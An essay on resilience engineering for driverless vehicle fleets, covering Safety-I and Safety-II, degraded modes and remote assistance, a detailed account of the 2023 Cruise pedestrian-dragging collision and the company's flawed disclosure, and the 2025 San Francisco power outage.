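# Resilience engineering and learning from failure in safety-critical autonomous systems

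## Resilience engineering and what it asks of an autonomous system

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how complex systems cope with surprise. Most of its cases come from places where people work under pressure, such as emergency rooms, air traffic control and space mission control. Resilience here means the ability of a system, including its people, to keep working or recover when events go beyond what its designers planned for. Autonomous machines, especially driverless cars, are a difficult case for the field because the person who used to handle surprises is no longer in the vehicle.

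### Origins

Resilience engineering dates from a symposium of fourteen safety researchers in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. Its leading figures, Erik Hollnagel, David Woods of Ohio State University and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, edited the field's founding book, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, in 2006. They and their contributors took resilience to mean a system's ability to adjust how it functions before or after a disturbance, so that it can keep working after a major mishap or under continuous stress. In *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the field's first twenty years, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) describe a shift in emphasis from returning to a stable state towards performing well under varying conditions.

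The founders of resilience engineering were reacting against a way of explaining accidents that Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, trace to Herbert Heinrich's 1931 domino model, in which each event triggers the next. In James Reason's later and subtler "Swiss cheese" model, harm occurs when the holes in several layers of defence line up. With either model, an investigator works backwards from the harm to a cause, then removes the cause or puts a barrier in front of it. Hollnagel and colleagues call this "find and fix". It assumes that one can understand a system by taking it apart, and that each part either works or has failed. They think these assumptions were reasonable for the industrial plants of the 1970s but not for the tightly connected systems that came later.

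*Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2022), a set of lecture slides, groups three failed NASA missions in 1999 with the run-up to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 as cases of systems growing brittle under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper". Columbia's physical failure was easy to identify, as a piece of insulating foam had struck the wing. Woods was more interested in the organisation's failure, which replacing a part would not fix. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes the accident as a vivid example of people discounting evidence under production pressure, although the indicators showed the system operating well outside its boundaries.

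### The vocabulary of automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving within set conditions. Cruise control and lane keeping are not ADSs, because a human still has to watch the road. The set conditions, called the system's operating limits or operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which it is meant to work. A driverless taxi might be limited to the surface streets of one city, by day and night, in any weather except snow.

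When an ADS cannot or should not continue, it seeks a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. Despite the name, reaching this state does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. A taxi that has stopped in front of a fire station may well have reached its minimal risk condition, but it could still block fire engines.

Remote assistance is information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle, without driving it. The person might confirm that a lane is closed, or propose a path around a parked lorry, while the automated driving system (ADS) continues to steer and brake. In remote driving, the remote person steers, which places different demands on the radio link.

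### The four abilities

Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities: to respond, to monitor, to learn and to anticipate. One hypothetical case illustrates all four. A driverless taxi turns into a street where firefighters are working, and a hose lies flat across the lane.

Hollnagel (2010) describes responding as dealing with regular and irregular conditions effectively and flexibly. The taxi stops short of the hose, a remote assistant sees through its cameras that the street is closed, and the taxi backs out along a route the assistant has approved.

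Monitoring means watching short-term developments and revising one's assessment of the risk. Hollnagel (2020) includes developments inside the organisation as well as outside it. For example, a supervisor in the operations centre notices that four taxis have requested help from the same block in ten minutes and that the wait for an assistant is getting longer. The supervisor closes the block to the fleet.

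Learning means understanding correctly what happened and why. Suppose a month earlier another taxi had driven over a hose and hurt nobody. A company that has learned from this can say whether the software failed to detect the hose or detected it and mistook it for a painted line. Its engineers have also looked up other cases where the fleet encountered a hose, including those it handled well.

Anticipation means looking further ahead, to long-term threats and opportunities and to the effects of one's own actions. Before the company opens in a second city, its staff ask the local fire department how it closes a street and what a crew would need from a taxi stuck inside the cordon.

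Hollnagel holds that a system lacking any of the four abilities is not resilient, however well it does on the others. This seems right for the taxi company. If it had excellent remote assistants but never learned from incidents, they would have to keep rescuing taxis from fire hoses. The four abilities are a useful checklist of where to look, but the list is not definitive. Herrera and colleagues point out that Hollnagel based it on pragmatic reasoning rather than data, and that he later suggested adding planning, communicating and adapting. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) gives a slightly different set that includes synchronising, which means adjusting how people in different roles coordinate so that they keep pace with events and do not work at cross purposes. This matters when a fire commander, a remote assistant and a recovery crew have to act together.

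### Robustness and the design basis

Robustness, the ability to withstand disturbances that the designers foresaw, is often called resilience. Woods (2015) sorted the uses of "resilience" into four groups: rebounding from trauma, robustness, the opposite of brittleness, and a network's capacity to keep adapting as conditions change. Woods regards using the word to mean robustness as a confusion and places the field's real work in the last two groups. The opposite of brittleness is also called graceful extensibility, a system's capacity to stretch when unexpected events push it past its boundaries.

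Nuclear engineers draw the line more sharply, using the term "design-basis event". This is an event that the specification requires the plant to withstand, such as an earthquake of a stated strength. Anything worse, or anything left out of the specification, is beyond the design basis. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the tsunami was higher than the one specified. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) describes how water flooded the electrical equipment in the basement and the instruments for monitoring the reactors stopped working. The operators had the training to cope and tried to, but the design left them without information or working controls.

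For a driverless car, the design basis is roughly its operating limits and the hazards that engineers considered and tested within them. If engineers have tested the car with hoses laid across a track, handling a hose on a city street calls for robustness. Handling firefighting foam that hides the kerb and lane markings, while an officer waves cars onto the pavement, probably calls for resilience. A car can exceed its design basis by leaving its operating limits, as when snow starts to fall, or by meeting something within those limits that nobody listed. Engineers can build a detector for the first case. The second is harder because the car has crossed no threshold that would necessarily trigger an alarm. An event's rarity is a poor guide to whether it is of this second kind. Woods calls such events "model surprise". They show that the designers' model of the world was wrong, whereas an unlikely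 event that the model included does not.

More robustness does not automatically bring more resilience. Woods draws on a result by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle, who found that systems highly optimised for the disturbances they were designed to handle become fragile to others. Their average performance rises, but so does the share of failures that are large collapses. Research on autonomous transport has mostly addressed foreseen disturbances. Johnsen and Kilskar, in *A Review of Resilience in Autonomous Transport to Improve Safety and Security*, found 50 relevant publications from 2010 to 2019, half of them on road vehicles, with no common definition of resilience. Much of the road research deals with faulty sensors, jammed communications and known types of cyberattack. Woods would class this as work on robustness. It is useful, but a developer who cites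 it has not yet shown that a fleet can handle disturbances nobody foresaw.

### The system is larger than the vehicle

In an ordinary car, the driver deals with the foam and the officer in a few seconds, without thinking of it as a safety function. The task still has to be done when there is no driver. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, a point Hollnagel and colleagues take up. In a driverless fleet, those tasks go to people elsewhere.

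Johnsen and Kilskar say that unanticipated situations challenge pre-programmed systems, and Woods calls adapting outside the plan a "fundamentally human capability". Both statements need some updating, because driving software trained on large amounts of data can handle many scenes for which nobody wrote a rule. But the software does not normally change itself on the road. When it meets a situation its training did not prepare it for, adaptation has to come from remote staff or from the next software release. Remote staff may need a minute or more, and they see only what the cameras and the radio link deliver. A new release may take days or weeks, and the engineers who write it see the event only after it is over.

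Experience with drones suggests that moving the human to a control room can make operations less safe, though the evidence is rough. Johnsen and Kilskar cite rates of 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for remotely operated drones, compared with one for crewed aircraft. They attribute much of the difference to neglect of human factors, such as poorly designed ground control stations. However, the figures are old, and drones do different jobs from crewed aircraft and their owners accept more losses.

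The other change is that vehicles running the same software share its failures. If one of them mistakes a hose for a painted line, the others are liable to do the same in the same circumstances, whereas we learn little about other human drivers when one of them makes that mistake. A single odd event is therefore evidence about the whole fleet. Updates are shared too, so one update can correct a fault in every vehicle or introduce a new one in all of them.

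This is why the unit of analysis has to be the vehicle together with its remote staff, engineers, managers and regulators. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a British and Japanese project, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend that engineers set resilience requirements for the service as a whole, such as a taxi service, before dividing them among vehicles, roadside sensors and cloud computers. Managers are included because they decide how many assistants are on shift. Regulators decide where the fleet may run, and can check whether the company's assumptions at approval still hold.

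Leveson recounts a hospital case that shows what an analyst misses by looking at only one component. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. But this operation was a new type that required the drug, and nobody told the nurse. The usual handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it, the electronic record did not specify who was responsible, and everyone involved thought somebody else was handling it. An analyst who records "nurse omitted medication" as the cause learns almost nothing. A remote assistant who approves a wrong path after a similar chain of events is in the same position as the nurse.

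Leveson, drawing on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, also lists three conditions that a design must meet before people can rescue a system. People must be able to detect that something has gone wrong, have accurate information about the system's current state while there is still time to use it, and have an action available that works. One can check a remote assistance centre against each condition. If the taxi sends no request because its software has classed the hose as paint, the assistants cannot detect the problem, however skilled they are.

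### Safety-I, Safety-II and their critics

Hollnagel is best known for contrasting two ideas of safety. Under Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and analysts study accidents and failures. Under Safety-II, it means that as many things as possible go right, and analysts study ordinary work. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that if an activity fails once in 10,000 times, analysts following Safety-I examine the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Their central claim is that success and failure both come from the adjustments people constantly make to cope with shortages of time, staff and information. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally several combine to cause a failure.

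Hollnagel and colleagues distinguish work as imagined, in the manual, from work as done. A manual for remote assistants might require them to check three camera views before approving a path. On a busy night they might glance at only one, nearly always without harm. A Safety-II analyst would want to know about this habit before it leads to a failure. The approach fits the machine less well, because Hollnagel and colleagues accept that a technological component either functions or fails, but not that people and organisations do. In a driverless fleet, Safety-II is therefore most useful for studying the work of the remote assistants, the field crews and the engineers who read the logs.

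Leveson co-edited the founding book of resilience engineering but later became a sharp critic of the field. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) says that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Before an accident happens, they list the hazards, meaning the states of a system that can lead to a loss, work out how each could arise, and try to design it out, for example by using connectors that physically cannot be joined the wrong way. Leveson has the stronger case on the history, although Hollnagel's definition of Safety-I does include responding to risks that someone has judged unacceptable, not only to accidents.

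In the later version of the critique, Leveson objects to the wording. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which is something going right, and poison its surroundings on the same day, so more things going right does not mean fewer things going wrong. Leveson also doubts that people learn much from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25 radiation machine hundreds of times before a design flaw led to a massive overdose. People who skip a step and see no harm conclude that the step was unnecessary.

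The taxi that drove over the hose is a fair test of this. Nobody was hurt and the passenger arrived, so a tally of good outcomes would include the trip. Hollnagel and colleagues wrote before Leveson's critique but partly answer it. They call the two views complementary, expect old methods to keep working for most adverse events, and want analysts to examine how work succeeds instead of merely counting successes. An analyst who examined that trip would notice the hose, but only if they already held that driving over a hose is dangerous whatever the outcome, and that judgement comes from hazard analysis. Studying ordinary operation therefore seems a worthwhile addition to hazard analysis but a weak substitute for it.

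Herrera and colleagues report a warning from Sidney Dekker, another prominent writer in the field, that praising flexibility can end up making front-line operators answerable for safety, and that analysts may assume a local adaptation is safe. Both dangers apply to remote assistants, who are easy to blame and whose shortcuts can look like skill.

Critics object that nobody can measure resilience. Hollnagel partly agrees. The *Epilogue* to the handbook *Resilience Engineering in Practice* states that counting accidents cannot measure resilience, because resilience is something a system does rather than something it has. Hollnagel instead proposes rating an organisation on the four abilities with a questionnaire, the Resilience Assessment Grid. Defenders can add that accident counts become less informative as a system gets safer, because there are fewer accidents to count.

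Woods offers something closer to an engineering quantity, the risk of saturation, which compares a system's remaining capacity with the demands that are coming. Twenty remote assistants who spend three minutes on each request can clear 400 requests an hour. At 300 requests an hour, they use three quarters of their capacity. At 500, the queue grows by 100 every hour and taxis wait in the road. An operator can calculate this in advance, and a regulator can ask for the calculation. But it covers only the demands that somebody thought to estimate, and it does not show whether the assistants would understand a strange scene. The objection therefore still holds in part, because one can measure some of the things that resilience depends on but there is no accepted measure of the whole.

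### The order of the work

When an autonomous system gets into trouble, the vehicle and its remote staff must first recover with whatever capabilities they still have. If many vehicles are affected at once, the operator has to support them all with staff and radio links sized for normal demand. Someone must then detect and report what happened, which is not automatic when no driver was there to notice. Investigators look for the causes. Engineers and managers restrict operation and redesign the system, often starting before the investigation ends, because other vehicles are still on the road with the same software. They then have to check that the fix worked and did not introduce a new failure. There are usually very few accidents to check against, so much of the evidence has to come from near misses, reconstructions and other operators' experience. Over the years, someone must also judge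 whether the organisation is learning or only closing individual incident reports.

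## Recovering during an incident: degraded modes, safe stops and remote help

In the first seconds of an incident, a driverless vehicle can rely only on its own software and whoever can connect to it in time. In *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) call recovery at run time "resilience by reaction", as opposed to "resilience by design", which engineers build in beforehand. They add that the two are intertwined. This is difficult for driverless vehicles because engineers have to write the reactions before they know what the incident will be.

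### From detection to resuming

Recovery starts with detection. The software monitors its own computers, sensors and brakes for malfunctions. It must also detect when conditions no longer fit the operating limits or the car has hit something. Engineers choose how much evidence should trigger a response. If they require too little, the car brakes unnecessarily. In August 2024, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because of this type of fault. According to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), the cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. Requiring a lot of evidence delays the response, and at 18 mph a car travels about 26 feet in a second.

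The system must next diagnose what happened, and its designers must decide how much the response should depend on that diagnosis. A precise diagnosis allows a response that fits the situation, but a wrong one can lead to a harmful response. Designers can instead have the system assume the worst whenever the evidence is poor. Cruise's collision software did this for the type of object hit, treating anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a person. But it tried to work out the exact place of impact rather than assume the worst.

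The software then chooses a degraded mode, in which it continues with reduced capability. The engineering firm Exponent described the five levels Cruise used in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs servicing | Drives normally for the rest of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then returns to base |
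| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system while steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car attempts simpler manoeuvres as it loses capabilities. This is sensible for faults inside the car, but the choice of manoeuvre depends only on the car's own condition. After a collision, the car may still work perfectly while somebody is lying under it. Cruise had a separate procedure for collisions, which failed in October 2023.

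Fallback at Levels 3 to 5 of driving automation ends in a minimal risk condition, and the main choice is between stopping in the lane and pulling over. Stopping in the lane is quick and relies little on sensors that may be damaged, but other vehicles can run into the car, and it may block an ambulance. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to locate the edge of the road and detect what lies between the car and the kerb. It also has to move, which is safe only if the software correctly identifies what is around and underneath the car.

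When an autonomous vehicle requests remote help, it must either act at once or wait for a reply. Cruise's remote assistants worked in Arizona, several hundred miles from San Francisco. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, explains that they stepped in only when the driving software sent a request, rather than watching the cars continuously. The software therefore determined when to call on a human and whether the car stood still until one replied. It makes sense to act at once when the danger is growing and the software's model of the scene is reliable, and to wait when the model is doubtful and standing still adds little risk.

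The last step is to decide whether to resume driving. A camera blinded by low sun recovers by itself, and the car can reasonably continue without human approval. If the software cannot identify why a fault appeared, the fault's disappearance is weaker evidence that the car is fit to drive. From level 3 upwards, Cruise sent staff to collect the car. This can leave a street blocked for longer, but someone can inspect the car before it carries passengers again.

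### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

By the autumn of 2023, San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis that stopped in traffic and obstructed emergency crews. In August a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, made the company run fewer of them. The October collision was much worse. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, reconstructed it in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) from the Exponent analysis and a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, both of which Cruise had commissioned.

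At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, next to a human-driven Nissan. The light turned green and both cars set off. A pedestrian then stepped onto the far crosswalk against her signal and crossed in front of the Cruise car first. In the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

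Oncoming traffic forced the pedestrian to stop in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, carried her for over a second and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise software had been tracking both her and the Nissan, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with its own route, not with each other. Soon after the impact, the software stopped tracking her consistently.

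She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. According to Exponent, a brake command at that moment would just have avoided her. The software sent one about half a second later, in response to an unidentified object, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph, only 0.5 mph below its peak speed. When Cruise published the reports, it wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck her. Exponent concluded only that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Even that is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own finding about braking, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the last useful moment to brake. Exponent argues more convincingly that a human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

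After the impact, however, the car did worse than a human driver would have. Its front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her, with her underneath. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

Two errors combined to make the car move after the collision. The collision software inferred where the impact had occurred from the tracking system's last recorded position for the woman. The car's body hid most of her from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, and they detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it ordered the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and should not have needed to move, but the digital map had the lane's edge in the wrong place,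 so the software looked for a better place to stop. According to Exponent, either a correct diagnosis or a correct map would probably have kept the car still.

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. At 3.8 seconds after the impact, the left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation had diverged enough from that of the other wheels to put the car into a degraded state. The car stopped at 8.8 seconds with a rear tyre on her legs. She survived with severe injuries, and Koopman cites a reported settlement of between $8 million and $12 million.

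Some of the recovery design did work. The car braked for an object it could not identify, on the assumption that it might be a person. It sent a video clip to the remote centre within seconds, and the voice link later let emergency crews tell the assistants to keep the car still. Most importantly, the wheel-slip response ended a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 100 feet. The software compared the wheels with each other and stopped the car when they did not match. A check of this kind can help beyond the design basis because nobody has to foresee the cause, which here was a trapped pedestrian. But the stop was slow, taking three seconds. Exponent called it immediate, but Koopman notes that the specification for that degraded state was to slow gradually, which is consistent with the time it took.

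The remote assistants could not have prevented the dragging, because the car sent a request for help but did not wait for an answer. When they connected, within five seconds of the impact, it was already partway through the pull-over. The public version of the Exponent analysis has many redactions, and the only reason it gives for moving so soon is to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been responding to public criticism that its cars blocked traffic. If so, an effort to keep streets clear contributed to the dragging.

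### What Cruise knew and what it disclosed

Cruise's contractors knew more that night than its managers did. In interview notes from the following week, one remote assistant described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another described seeing the car already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes show that they knew there had been a serious collision and that the car moved afterwards, but it is less certain that they realised she was underneath it as it moved. Even so, Koopman finds no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which a bystander did about two minutes after the impact.

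A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and took over 100 photographs and videos. Someone told the contractor to bring the phone in instead of uploading the files through the usual channel, apparently to protect the victim's privacy, so the files did not reach the incident database until 2:23 the next morning. Cruise had meanwhile classified the event as a minor collision for about two hours. The complete video from the car was ready at 2:14, but the system did not alert staff until all the car's other data had finished uploading at 6:28. According to Quinn Emanuel, the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 from an engineer who had worked it out from the remote centre's data.

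By then over 200 people had joined or were joining an online "war room" that focused on the press. Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car alone and left out the Nissan, and executives wanted to correct them. The communications staff told reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. At first they did not know this was wrong, but they kept saying it into the afternoon of 3 October, after senior managers had discussed the dragging.

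Cruise briefed its regulators the same day. Staff planned to play the complete video and answer questions, expecting officials to see for themselves what had happened. In the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, an engineer's home internet connection kept failing and the officials did not see the dragging clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it, although a company lawyer had called it the biggest issue during the preparatory meeting. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video early that afternoon. An hour later it filed the mandatory written report, which omitted the dragging, as did the ten-day report. The DMV said it learned of the movement from another agency. The video first played properly in a late-afternoon meeting with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, where officials asked whether the car was moving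 with the woman underneath it and Cruise confirmed that it was.

That afternoon, the engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and the chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case". So cars with the same collision response stayed on public roads for over three weeks.

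The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere else. In early November it recalled 950 driving systems. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a defect that could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground. The description doesn't mention the map error. Cruise updated the collision detection software and wrote that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. It installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before restarting.

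The chief executive resigned, other leaders left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reporting (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). In November, Cruise agreed to pay a further $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The following month, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The collision was therefore not the only cause of the closure, though a year with hardly any driverless service probably contributed.

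### The law firm's account and its critics

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 205,000 documents. It harshly criticised the company's leadership for poor judgement, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that nobody was in charge of disclosure. On the central question, it found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, since staff had tried to play the full video and had sent it to NHTSA within hours.

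Koopman accepts the criticism of Cruise's culture but thinks the law firm's scope was too narrow. Quinn Emanuel did not assess the safety of the cars or of Cruise's operations, and stressed that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman replies that this is only narrowly true, because other people's mistakes are part of normal traffic and the Nissan's driver did not start the pull-over. He draws lessons instead from the software's failure to anticipate a collision in the next lane, the decision to move without waiting, and the lack of any sign that the remote operation had practised for a serious injury. His account is more useful than the law firm's for designing a recovery procedure, although it relies on the same redacted evidence.

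The finding on intent warrants caution. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview any regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, notes that the firm's report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none from General Motors. Smith also argued that at some point Cruise was misleading the public intentionally, whatever happened in the meetings with regulators. The law firm itself found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

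Ten months later, Cruise admitted to more than the law firm had found. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. The charge concerned the written report, whereas the law firm's finding was mostly about the briefings, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. But the admission makes it difficult to describe the whole affair as a series of good-faith mistakes.

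### When stopping causes the harm

A car in doubt should not always stop, despite what the Cruise case might suggest. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused problems. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a mass shooting nearby. In bad weather in the same city, several cars pulled over as their software required but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. Other robotaxis stopped in place during a power cut in San Francisco.

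Like the taxi in front of the fire station, each of these cars could have counted as being in a minimal risk condition. The software assesses only the risk from the car's own motion, not the risk to people who need the road. Tandon and colleagues argue that the minimal risk condition assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle, an assumption that often fails for an ambulance crew in a narrow street.

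Their evidence shows that these harms happen, but not how often. They present the table as a sample, and it includes no mileage or count of harmless stops for comparison. Four of its eleven entries are about vehicles that moved when they should not have, including one that drove away from police officers during a traffic stop. They also describe the Cruise accident at one point as a sudden stop that caused more harm, but the timeline shows that the stop was correct and the further injury came from moving again.

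Tandon and colleagues propose that cars should be able to recognise people with authority and take instructions from them on the spot. One gesture-recognition system they cite correctly recognised traffic controllers' signals almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. The test used a limited set of gestures under controlled conditions, without the smoke or blocked views of a real emergency. They also want cars to follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the kerb", after checking that the instruction is safe and lawful. The software should estimate its confidence both in what a gesture means and in whether the person giving it has authority, because people without authority can make the same gestures.

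Their other proposals are better remote guidance and a central system for reporting incidents. Remote guidance seems the most immediately useful, since the staff and video links already exist, but it does little for a fire crew waiting for someone to answer. Responders also need a quick way to move the car themselves.

### When a machine should wait for a human

After a collision, the car should wait if moving is likely to do more harm than standing still until a human answers. Let *p* be the probability that somebody is under the car or against it, and *M* the harm if the car then moves. Let *q* be the probability that the stationary car causes harm during the wait, for instance because another vehicle runs into it, and *S* the size of that harm. The car should wait when

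*p* × *M* > *q* × *S*.

Suppose, for illustration, that one pedestrian collision in 50 leaves the person under the car, that moving the car would harm them as seriously as a crash caused by leaving it there, and that a remote assistant needs one minute to check. Moving at once would then be justified only if a car stopped there caused a serious injury more often than once every 50 minutes. That is very unlikely on a city street with a 25 mph limit and the car's hazard lights flashing. Now suppose the car has scraped a parked van with nobody nearby, and the chance that someone is under the car is one in 10,000. The break-even point becomes about one serious injury per week of standing there. On a fast road just beyond a bend, the danger could well exceed that, and the car should pull over without asking the assistant.

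The weakness of this calculation is that the car has to estimate *p* with the same sensors that may just have failed. On 2 October the software was wrong about where the woman was. But it had correctly treated the object it hit as a possible person, because it did so with everything that was not a large object or vehicle. A good rule should depend on that cruder and more reliable information:

*After an impact with anything that might be a person, or after losing track of a person close to the car, the car stops and does not move until a human has confirmed where everyone is.*

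This rule would have kept the Cruise car still despite the false side impact and the map error. Koopman similarly recommends that a car not move until the position of every vulnerable person, including anyone possibly under the car, is unambiguous, and considers a brief wait justified whatever the public pressure to clear the road.

The rule needs an exception for immediate danger, such as a car standing on a railway crossing, but it should not have a timer that lets the car move when nobody answers. The remote centre may be overloaded or the radio link broken while a person is still under the car. If nobody answers, the car should stay put while the operator calls the emergency services and sends someone. The remote assistant also needs a live view from all the cameras. The first clips from the Cruise car showed the impact but not the dragging, so someone who relied on them could have approved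 a movement with the woman still trapped.

Waiting would have done almost no harm in the Cruise case. The assistants connected about three seconds after the car first stopped, it was already in the outermost lane, and the emergency crews wanted it to stay there. In other situations, waiting can do serious harm. The car blocks a lane for a minute or more, perhaps much longer if the assistant cannot see enough and has to send staff. Passengers sit in a stationary car in traffic, other drivers swerve around it, and an ambulance may be stuck behind it. Remote assistants can also be wrong, and one gave a robotaxi the wrong answer about a school bus.

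The same inequality usually gives the opposite answer for a car that has hit nothing and is blocking a fire engine. Nobody is likely to be underneath, so *p* is tiny, while every minute of delay may lead to a death. The car should move as soon as it detects a clear path, or let the firefighters move it.

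## Coping with a disturbance that affects a whole fleet

A remote assistance centre that copes with one stopped car can fail when several hundred stop together. Cars usually request help for unrelated reasons, so the requests are spread out over time and a small team can handle them. A power cut or a flood gives every car in the area the same problem, and because the cars run the same software, many of them react in the same way within minutes.

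Developers say that their vehicles stay safe when nobody answers a request for remote help. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that an Aurora driverless truck would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A taxi at a crowded city junction may have nowhere to pull off, so a quick reply matters more. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote in its own letter to Markey that it plans staffing by forecasting requests by city, time of day and expected mileage, and that each assistant returns to a common pool after an exchange that typically lasts seconds.

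A shared team of remote assistants works well as long as the cars' requests for help are independent. If a fleet sends an average of four independent requests a minute to eight assistants who can together answer 16, demand will exceed their capacity in about one minute every 20 months. That estimate doesn't hold on a day when every car meets the same problem, and a manager who has seen the team three-quarters idle all year will have had no warning of it.

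### Graceful extensibility and saturation

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility starts from the premise that every system has finite resources and faces changing conditions. A system can therefore adapt only within a certain range, and events will eventually push it to the limit of that range. Woods calls a system saturated when demands have exhausted its capacity to respond. A brittle system's performance collapses beyond that point, but a hospital emergency department can keep working after a mass-casualty accident by bringing in new resources and changing its priorities.

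The reserves have to arrive before saturation. Fire commanders hold crews back because a commander who waits until another crew is certainly needed will get it too late. Woods calls the resulting failure decompensation, in which responses become too slow and stale to keep up with events. Woods also warns that people tend to be overconfident about where their system's limits are.

A manager can use the theory to decide what to watch, but needs queueing calculations to work out how many assistants to keep in reserve. The San Francisco power failure of December 2025 shows what those calculations must cover.

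### The San Francisco power failure

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and for several hours they had no notable trouble. In some cases, however, a car sends a request for a human assistant to confirm that it may proceed, then waits for a reply. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) wrote that at about 5 p.m. these requests began to rise well above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or returning them to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

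The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published the following week. The company had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution in its early deployment, and the rule had worked in smaller outages. It caused little trouble when the fleet was small, and nobody had revised it as the fleet grew. Woods lists "getting stuck in outdated approaches" as another way systems become brittle, and the unrevised rule seems a clear case.

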